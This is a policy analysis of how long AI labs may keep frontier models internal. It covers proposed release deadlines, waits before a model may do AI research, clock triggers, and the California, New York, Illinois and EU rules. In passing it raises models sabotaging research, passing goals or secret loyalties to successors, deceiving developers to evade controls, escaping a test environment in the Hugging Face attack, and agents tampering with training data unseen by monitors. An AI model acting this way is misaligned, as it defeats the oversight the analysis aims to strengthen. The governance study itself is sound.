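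Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal would also require a lab whose models reached certain benchmark scores to keep an up-to-date public leaderboard of its best internal results. The lab would also publish a safety case, a written argument for why its work was not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it openly without clearing their comments first. Outsiders could then follow the gap between the lab's internal and public models as it opened, although they would have to trust the lab's own tests.

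ARI's blueprint would require labs to file confidential reports with the federal government. It copies the rules for companies listed on US stock exchanges, which report every quarter and announce major events in between. It would cover labs that have started training a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, these labs would report how much of their computing power went to AI systems working autonomously on AI research, and what share of the results a human had examined. These figures are easier to audit than a lab's estimate of how many researchers its AI has replaced, which the blueprint accepts only as a supplement.

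The four-day report covers sudden changes in the automation of research, whichever model causes them. A model that suddenly became much more persuasive but did no AI research would not trigger a report. It would fall under a different part of the plan, which requires each lab's safety framework to cover manipulation, hacking and other risks, and to specify when the lab must notify the government. Both parts apply to models in internal use. But labs would have to publish a model's test results only when they released it, so the public might never see results for a model that was never released.

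Keeping the filings confidential protects trade secrets but limits how much they can reduce insider advantage. ARI would have the government publish an annual report combining data from all the labs, and would require public summaries only on safety, testing and oversight. Officials would know about a lab's lead, but most of the people it might threaten would not. Kokotajlo expects labs to tell the White House anyway, and worries that a president who already knows will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, reports that go only to the executive add few independent checks. It would help to send them also to legislators of all parties, as Davidson and colleagues recommend.

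Officials also need the expertise to understand what labs tell them. The think tank IFP wants Congress to pass transparency legislation covering automated AI research. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year.

Declarations attracted more political interest in 2026 than any duty to share a model. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a 25 June bill that would require developers to report models' dangerous capabilities. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, described a September measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how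 they use AI*, reported on ARI's framework while a federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Much of the appeal of declarations is probably that they require little of labs and carry little risk of putting a dangerous model in the wrong hands.

### No proposal sets a number of days

As of early December 2026, no known proposal gives a lab a set number of days to release a model after first using it internally. Kokotajlo's rule for public access allows no private period. The main proposals are listed below, from the strongest duty to the weakest.

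| Duty | Proposed by | Who receives what | Deadline | Effect on insider advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Kokotajlo | Everyone can use the model through an API | As soon as any employee has access | Largest; insiders keep their chips and lower costs |
| Internal model transparency | Author of the 2026 essay | Researchers at rival labs can use the model | As soon as the lab deploys it internally | Large between labs; none for the public |
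| Research access | AI Futures Project | At least 10,000 outside researchers can test the model | While the model is in internal use | Moderate; exposes faults more than it equalises power |
| Access by capability | Davidson and colleagues | Different groups get strategy, cyber, AI-research and military abilities | None, except that evaluators go before staff | Potentially large, if recipients can act independently |
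| Analog model | Upadhyay and colleagues | Everyone can download a much smaller model | 1–3 months after deployment of a released model | Small |
| Public declaration | Kokotajlo and Ball; AI Futures Project | Everyone learns what internal models can do | Once models reach set scores, for the leaderboard | Reduces secrecy; access stays unequal |
| Confidential declaration | ARI | The government learns how far AI has automated research | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Small outside government |

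According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the US commerce secretary suspend a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The lab would not have to release anything when an order expired.

A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would set a 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a lab's safety framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the framework would have to cover decisions about internal use. Labs would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deployed it, but they would not have to release the model itself.

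The published suggestion closest in form to a time limit is that labs disclose information about any internal model well ahead of their public ones once they have used it for longer than a certain period. Labs would not have to release the model, and the suggestion does not specify how long the period should be.

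## Would a compulsory wait before internal use serve the same purpose?

A compulsory wait would serve part of the purpose. It would slow a lab that uses each new model to build the next one, but outsiders would not get access to the model or learn that it exists. The waits proposed in 2026 ranged from two weeks to nine months. The public would get a model before the lab's own researchers could use it only if the lab released it before the wait ended.

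### What Amodei's wait would forbid

Labs have used AI for years to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. Recursive self-improvement with no human involved is at the other extreme. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei wants a principled line somewhere between the two, and offers the wait as a promising way to draw it. Labs could still use AI to help with AI research, but they would have to wait before using each new model for it.

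The legal wait would prohibit using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has made a similar voluntary commitment. For 14 days after it trains "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not apply the model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) quotes both the legal clause and the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

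The differences in wording could matter as much as the number of days. Anthropic's version depends on the purpose of the research, while the legal version depends on the effect of the model's work. Suppose an engineer has the new model fix a fault in the software that assigns jobs to the lab's chips. The fix isn't research aimed at better models, but it lets the lab train its next model sooner. Anthropic's wording probably allows it, and the legal wording might not. The legal clause also doesn't specify whose model it is or who is using it, so it could stop a rival from buying access and using the model for the same work, whereas Anthropic's promise covers only its own conduct. But that promise applies to any advance at the frontier, while the legal clause would allow small improvements.

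Anthropic's staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The exemption requires someone to separate safety research from capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any computing that helps make models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Their list includes training runs, experiments on algorithms and the filtering of training data, which Amodei calls mundane. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases.

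### How much delay a wait would buy

During the wait, research continues with the lab's previous model, so a 60-day wait sets the lab back by less than 60 days. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast as the old one. In 60 days with the old model, the researchers do what they could have done in 30 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. If the new model would make them only 10% faster, they lose about five and a half days. A wait of L days sets the lab back by L × (1 − 1/r) days, where r is the factor by which the new model would speed up research. The formula holds as long as building the next model takes longer than the wait.

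These losses add up over successive models, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. They also grow if new models start to arrive before earlier waits end, because researchers then fall two or three models behind.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's wait in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. In the simulation, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrived 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock attribute the small effect to the old AI model, which is only slightly behind the new one and keeps working during the wait. They compare the 126-day delay, about a third of a year, with the extra year or two that Amodei's first essay on pacing argued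 could greatly reduce the risk.

Lifland published similar estimates on behalf of the AI Futures Project on 1 December. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

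The two sets agree well, but they come from the same family of models, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's clause covers only significantly more capable models, so a lab that improved its models in small steps might seldom have to wait.

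The results also depend on how quickly AI research would speed up without a wait. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) altered the AI Futures Project's model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a promising test result will be useful in practice. This moved the forecast arrival of AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. If the altered forecast is closer to the truth, each new AI model speeds up research less, r is smaller, and a wait of the same length probably gains less time. The estimates in the table may therefore be somewhat too high.

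A wait would also affect only a lab's research labour, and research depends on computing power too. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once the estimate allows for the extra computing power a lab would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. In one of that analysis's equations, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If going back to an older model halved the lab's effective labour and computing power stayed the same, progress would fall by about a third (1 − 0.5^0.55 ≈ 0.32).

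Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on computing power. In the blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a lab's computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if the cap began in January 2027. That is about three times what Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, although the two estimates measure slightly different things. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as equally good or slightly better than waits. They would ideally have both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later.

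### Is 14 days worth having?

Häggström calls Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, and that all progress halts during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. His estimate is longer than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because their simulated lab keeps working with its older model while it waits.

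He objects even more to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei rejects the premise. He believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he considers stopping infeasible and undesirable. Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

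If one lab waited 60 days while its rivals did not, and so reached full automation of AI research two months late, it could lose most of its lead over its US rivals. A two-week wait would reduce that lead much less. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the leading US labs are usually no more than a few months apart, and that the US is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The disagreement with Häggström is therefore about whether it matters who builds superintelligence first. If a rival's superintelligence would be just as deadly as Anthropic's, Anthropic loses nothing that matters by waiting, but if Anthropic's would be safer, a long wait by Anthropic alone might increase the danger.

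*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the strategy behind the voluntary steps. Anthropic hopes that other labs will copy its good practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz replies that other labs also copy Anthropic's race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still far from adequate. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that a leading lab can do more to improve other labs' practices but also speeds up the whole field. Even if every lab copied the 14 days, the gain would be only about a month on Gould and Bostock's estimate.

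The AI Futures Project is more supportive of the idea. Lifland calls the delay from a 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. By comparison, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. But he wants a longer wait, and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

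### The nine-month rule

The same group had already suggested a much longer wait in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing. One of the four options for US regulation in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let labs use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The nine-month figure is a best guess. A more complicated alternative would cap the Epoch Capabilities Index score of any model that does AI research.

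If the rule had applied to Anthropic on 5 December 2026, its researchers could have used Claude Mythos Preview, assuming that its training had finished by the time staff got the first version in February. They could not have used Claude Fable 5 or either of its two successors, even though Anthropic had already released all three to the public.

A fixed wait before internal use becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up, whereas a fixed limit on the time before release becomes looser. If progress were nine times as fast as it has been recently, as in Davidson's scenario, a 60-day wait would leave the lab's research tools behind its best model by about 18 months of progress at the recent rate. The AI Futures Project thinks this feature could win over people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since the rule would burden labs little if the doubters are right. The wait would also delay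 when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

A model's age is a poor indicator of whether it is safe. Even if a lab caught a model trying to shape its successor, a nine-month rule would let the model do AI research once it was nine months old. The AI Futures Project would therefore ideally cap each lab's risk, as estimated by outside assessors. It considers an age rule less precise but easier to check.

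Auditors would still have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research. Testing, monitoring and safety research could be exempt, unless labs abused the exemptions. Auditors would also need a full account of the lab's computing power. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that researchers could otherwise do forbidden work on machines that nobody was watching.

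### When the public would get the model first

A compulsory wait could let the public use a model before the lab's researchers may use it for AI research, but only if the wait is longer than the time the lab takes to release the model. The AI Futures Project calls this reversal of the usual order a "negative internal-public gap" and expects it to help society respond.

The table tests each wait using dates from the release of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. Each wait starts on 24 February 2026, when staff got the first version of Mythos Preview, because the date training ended is not public. The table treats the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June as the public release and leaves out the suspension that began three days later. This comparison assumes that the rule would not have changed either date.

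| Rule | First day the model could do AI research | Who would have had it first |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 24 February | Researchers, by 105 days |
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 10 March | Researchers, by 91 days |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 25 April | Researchers, by 45 days |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 25 May | Researchers, by 15 days |
| 90 days after public release (Patel) | 7 September | The public, by 90 days |
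| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 24 November | The public, by 168 days |

Even Amodei's longest initial wait would have ended before the public got the model. But if Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, customers would have had the model 48 days before the end of a 90-day wait for internal use.

Postponing a release lengthens the time that researchers have a model before the public does, because the compulsory wait ends whether or not the model has been released. Eadicicco reported Anthropic's pause on general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). While the pause lasts, Anthropic's researchers can start using a new model after 14 days, but the public can't use it at all. A nine-month wait would delay the researchers longer, but they would still get the model before the public if it were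 never released.

### Release before research

In a June 2026 footnote, *Beware delaying public deployment* suggested that labs instead release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research, at least once models are nearly able to automate that research. The aim is to use a model first where mistakes do less damage than they would in AI research, although the paper acknowledges that internal use might help a lab judge the model's alignment.

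Patel's proposed rule sets the period at 90 days of public use. Under this rule, a lab gains research time by releasing early, which it would not under Amodei's wait. A lab racing to superintelligence would therefore have a reason to do the release work it would otherwise skip.

Patel argues for this order on the grounds that if a lab can't trust its safeguards to control a model in public, it certainly shouldn't trust them while the model builds something more powerful. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums up the principle as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

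Patel goes further and claims that before a lab lets a model build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve before releasing the model. This seems too strong. A public model must withstand strangers who want help making a bioweapon, while a lab can choose which employees use an internal one. A model could therefore be safe with a small, vetted research team but unsafe with millions of customers. Patel is more convincing about monitoring. If a lab's monitors can't spot a model helping a customer make a weapon, they may also miss a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data.

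Early release could also help competitors. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since other developers could use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. A foreign lab beyond the reach of US law could start using the model for research on release day, 90 days before the developer could. If the public version refused frontier AI research, as Patel would allow, outsiders would never see the model do the work the rule covers. They could learn a lot about its honesty and reliability, but much less about how it behaves when asked to design another AI.

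### What insiders could still do

A compulsory wait would have its greatest effect on the compounding step of the insider-advantage argument. If all labs had to wait, the leader might stay the same number of months ahead, but those months would amount to less progress. In Davidson's scenario, slowing progress from nine times the recent rate to six would cut a four-month lead from three years of progress at the recent rate to two. If only the leading lab waited, its rivals would start to catch up.

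The delay would also give testers time to examine a model before it influences its successor. That matters if someone has secretly made the model loyal to a few people, because it could pass the loyalty on. Two weeks is not long for such work. METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of the Hugging Face attack 44 days after the end of the week they studied. Investigating an attack is different from testing a new model, but a similar effort would fit into 60 days but not 14.

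None of the waits limits uses outside AI research, so an executive could still use the model to plan a political campaign the day after training ended, even if the lab never released it. Hacking is harder to separate from permitted work, because Anthropic's experiment allows security work, and a model that can find flaws in the lab's own network can also find them in other people's networks.

The wait wouldn't alert outsiders either. Amodei would combine it with other duties that might, including embedded evaluators and public disclosure of serious incidents. The principles Lifland quotes would also require labs to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. But these duties would at most give the public information, not access to the model.

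Patel's rule puts more pressure on a lab to share, which should work on a lab that is still racing. It would do little to stop a small group whose current model was already good enough for its purposes, because the group could give up the next model and keep using the current one.

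## What should start the clock, and what do present laws require?

A release deadline needs a trigger, the event that starts the clock. Five triggers are plausible, and for a single model they can occur months apart. Present laws are little help in choosing one, because they require labs to report on internal use but set no deadline for ending it.

### One model, five starting dates

A hypothetical lab is training a model in early 2027. It starts with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from text and other data. Every week the lab saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. On 8 February an engineer finds that one checkpoint can write working code after a little extra training. Pretraining ends on 1 March. On 15 March, while a small team is still testing the model, a tester has it repair software that the lab uses for its AI experiments. The rest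 of the staff get access on 12 April. On 26 April the lab finishes its benchmark tests, and the model scores 182 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above a hypothetical legal threshold of 180.

| Trigger | Date for this model | End of a 90-day limit | Who could confirm the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First usable checkpoint | 8 February | 9 May | The training team |
| End of pretraining | 1 March | 30 May | The training team, or an auditor with the training logs |
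| First use in AI research | 15 March | 13 June | The user, or an auditor who can read what users asked the model to do |
| First use outside the testing team | 12 April | 11 July | Most of the staff, or an auditor with the access records |
| Measured capability threshold | 26 April | 25 July | The lab's testers, or outsiders who can repeat the tests |

The choice of trigger moves the deadline by 77 days, nearly as much as the length of the limit itself.

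A lab can date the end of pretraining from its logs, which record when a job stops running on its chips. This trigger also suits a waiting period, because Amodei's proposal and the nine-month rule both count from the end of training. But labs keep training a model long after pretraining, and a lab that fed the model another batch of data in April could argue that pretraining had not ended in March. The trigger also comes rather early for a release limit. The lab would spend much of its 90 days teaching the model to follow instructions and testing it, before most of the staff had gained anything from it.

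Starting the clock at the first usable checkpoint would cover private use from the beginning, but whether a checkpoint is usable depends on the task. The February checkpoint could write code but might have been very bad at planning a research project. An auditor could determine the date only by testing old checkpoints one by one, and only if the lab had kept them.

Starting the clock when a model is first used in AI research would most closely match people's worries about recursive self-improvement. But the tester's repair job may have taken ten minutes, and deciding whether it counts requires the same difficult distinction between AI research and other work that a waiting period does. The clock would also never start for a model that executives used only for political strategy.

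First use outside the testing team is probably the easiest date to prove. It appears in access records, and hundreds of employees who know it could contradict a false date. Anthropic published this date for Claude Mythos Preview as 24 February 2026. The lab and the regulator could still disagree about who is a tester, particularly if the testing team is large and does useful work while testing.

A capability threshold has the advantage of exempting weaker models. Outsiders with access to the model could also repeat the tests later, but they would have no similar way to check the date staff first used it. However, the score is imprecise. If it has the eleven-point uncertainty range of the index scores for recent models, a score of 182 is compatible with anything from about 176.5 to 187.5, so the lab could dispute whether the model had passed 180. The clock would also start when the lab measures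 an ability, which may be well after the model gains it. This model could probably do in March most of what the lab measured in late April, so slow testing would give the lab more time even if nobody intended the delay.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the trade-off behind these choices. A rule can depend on what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive infrastructure. This kind of rule targets the right thing, but regulators can't easily check what the lab tells them. A mechanical rule, such as a cap on the total computing power used to run the model, is easier to verify and harder to game, but it may cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

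A mechanical trigger can distinguish limited testing from wide internal use without anyone having to decide who is a tester. Suppose the clock started once the lab had run the model for a million chip-hours. Testers who kept 500 chips busy from 1 March would use 12,000 chip-hours a day, or about half a million by 12 April. If the general staff got access that day and kept another 20,000 chips busy, the total would pass a million on 13 April. If the supposed testers had been running 20,000 chips since 1 March, the clock would have started on 3 March.

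The best starting point for a release limit is therefore probably first use outside the testing team, with a chip-hour cap as a backstop. The cap would need a sensible number, and nobody has proposed one. It would also miss important use by a handful of executives if they used few chip-hours.

### What "deploy" means in law

Existing rules on deploying a model may already cover internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that in most cases "deploy" could be interpreted more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

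That finding is about how the words could be read, and a lab's lawyers would argue for the narrower reading. California, New York and Illinois have since removed the ambiguity in the labs' favour. All three define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, excluding third parties who get the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A lab that gives a model only to its staff and outside testers has therefore not deployed it, and does not have to publish the transparency report that these laws require for a newly deployed model.

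The three laws deal with internal use in separate provisions. A lab must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews its safeguards before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". None of the laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much staff use the model, or to how far the company relies on the results. In the example, extensive use might have begun on 12 April, or weeks later, when most of the lab's engineers had come to depend on the model.

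### What three US states require

California's SB 53 (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits.

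All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties on internal use apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
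| Who receives summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the agency accepts |
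| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of labs | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A lab that had made no such assessment would have nothing to send, although it might be breaking its own framework, which is also an offence. None of the three laws requires a summary to name the model or give the date when staff started using it.

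The definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An executive who carefully directs a model to help win an election or crush a competitor fits none of these three categories. Labs therefore largely do not have to assess the insider advantage that motivates a release limit.

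Incident reporting has a similar limitation. Labs must report harm from a catastrophic risk and certain events that cause death or injury. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, since no one is known to have died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. That might depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI to escape their test environment. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

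The public does not see the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from public-records laws, and other officials might not see them either. New York expressly lets its office pass the summaries to other government bodies, but the equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports and not the summaries. This falls well short of the disclosure to legislators that Davidson and colleagues recommend.

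If the invented lab sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the three states might first hear of any risk from the model on 30 June 2027, 79 days after staff got it on 12 April. The lab could keep the model internal for another five years, filing summaries every quarter, and still comply with all three laws.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act presumes systemic risk once training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Notice is due within two weeks after a model meets that condition, or after the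 company learns that it will. For a frontier model, this deadline could fall long before any of the staff can use the model.

The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the three US states.

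Labs can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is optional. A lab that signs it must adopt a safety framework that takes into account the models it is developing, selling or using, and must give the EU's AI Office access to the framework within five business days of its confirmation. The lab must also run light evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It chooses these points itself and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access, among other things. The Code therefore covers much the same events as the five triggers above, but reaching a trigger point leads only to an evaluation.

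The most detailed document is the Model Report, which contains evaluation results, random samples of the model's outputs and the lab's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It is due by the time the lab places the model on the market, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the lab supplies an interim report.

It's unclear whether any of this applies to a purely internal model. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it usually does. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals, or explanatory notes, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The same recital exempts purely internal processes, but this exemption doesn't appear to extend to models with systemic risk. The Act also exempts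 systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think a lab could use this exemption for AI that speeds up commercial model development.

This argument may conflict with Kwon and Casper's claim that EU regulators won't get Model Reports on internal models. They reason that those reports are due only when a model goes on the market. But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the report should be due that day too. The EU would then have a much stronger disclosure rule for internal models than any US state. Kwon and Casper rely heavily on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo review, and they acknowledge that key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

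The Code is clearer about accidents. A lab must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. This duty applies throughout a model's life, including before release. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits these rules much better than it fits the state laws.

### What an internal-use report contains

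The legal texts give labs considerable freedom over what to write. The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tries to set one standard for what they write that would satisfy the California and New York laws and the EU Code.

The main part of the report is an argument that the model is safe to deploy internally. The lab describes its safeguards and the remaining risks, and supports the argument with indicators for each way harm could arise. It can usually focus on its most capable or riskiest internal model. Maheshwari and colleagues intend the indicators on insider threats to be shared confidentially, mainly with regulators, because a public account of how an employee might misuse a model could help someone do it.

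Under the guide, a lab would write a report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. The invented lab would produce its report around 12 April, when staff got the model, instead of waiting for the end of the quarter. This trigger resembles one for a release limit, but the guide is voluntary and the report doesn't limit how long the lab can keep the model internal.

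Even a good report can be wrong, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concedes that outsiders struggle to confirm one without access to the models and the systems around them. It adds that labs have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. That seems optimistic, because a framework describes a lab's procedures and reveals little about what any one model can do. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a lab that wants to protect its lead can write very little.

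Direct access is a better check, and four companies have voluntarily allowed it. The same paper reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to cover several companies.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. Their January 2026 paper covers the EU rules, the laws of California and New York, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It does not cover the Illinois law, which came later.

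One gap is unclear scope. The state laws don't define "extensive" use. The federal bill would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced system without complying with its requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore have no effect on a lab that kept its model internal.

Another gap arises because laws tend to be written for products that a company finishes, has assessed and then sells. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so the lab can keep changing it. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a lab assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the lab judged each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose between reports. Frequent changes also make it unclear whether a later version restarts the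 clock on a release limit.

The hardest gap to close is officials' lack of information about internal models. Users, journalists and competitors notice things about a public model whatever the company discloses, but an internal model gets no such outside scrutiny. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. In New York, officials can learn from registration which labs exist, but not which models those labs are using. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has inspectors at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data.

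These are gaps in legal texts, and Kwon and Casper don't document a lab that has exploited them, though the information gap would make such a case hard to find. Illinois narrows that information gap somewhat. From 2028, its auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what a lab has published, and the lab must publish a summary of their findings. But the auditors must check only whether the lab follows the law and its own procedures, not how far its best internal model is ahead of its public ones.

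### What a release limit would add

The three state laws, the EU's AI Act and its Code do not limit how long a lab can keep a model internal. They also do not require a lab to release a model, or share it with rivals or researchers, after a period of internal use. Their deadlines apply to paperwork, accidents and registration.

A time limit on release would need a start date for each model, which no US state currently collects. It would also need a deadline for the lab to meet a set duty, whether or not it has found any catastrophic risk. Even the weakest such duty, a public declaration, would inform people outside the few offices that receive information confidentially.

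The existing penalties would be too small to enforce such a duty. The smallest lab that these state laws cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine would be less than a day's revenue. A lab that expected a research lead from keeping its model internal would willingly pay that. Kwon and Casper suggest fines in proportion to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, or a ban on external releases until the lab complies. If the offence were a failure to release, however, a ban on releases would prolong it.

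Labs must register in New York and Illinois from January 2027, so officials will know which labs to ask. New York's office may also consider further reporting requirements by regulation, and could probably use that power to make labs report when staff first used each model. Forcing a lab to release a model would almost certainly take a new law.

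## When do two models count as having the same capability?

A release limit requires a regulator to compare models in two situations. When a lab updates a model its staff already use, the regulator has to decide whether the result is a new model with its own deadline. When the lab releases a model, the regulator has to decide whether it is as good as the one the staff use. Scores on a list of named tasks are probably the best basis for both decisions, but a test of ordinary size often won't be enough to settle either one.

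The invented lab gave its staff a model on 12 April 2027, so a 90-day limit runs out on 11 July. Suppose it trains the model further and gives staff a better version on 1 June. The lab must release that version by 11 July if it counts as the same model, or by 30 August if it counts as a new one. A lab that wanted more time would argue that the model had changed a lot, but if it later released something weaker than its staff were using, it would argue that the difference mattered little. Using the same margin for both decisions leaves the lab less room to argue both ways, because a difference large enough to earn a new deadline is also large enough for the released model to fail the comparison with the one staff use.

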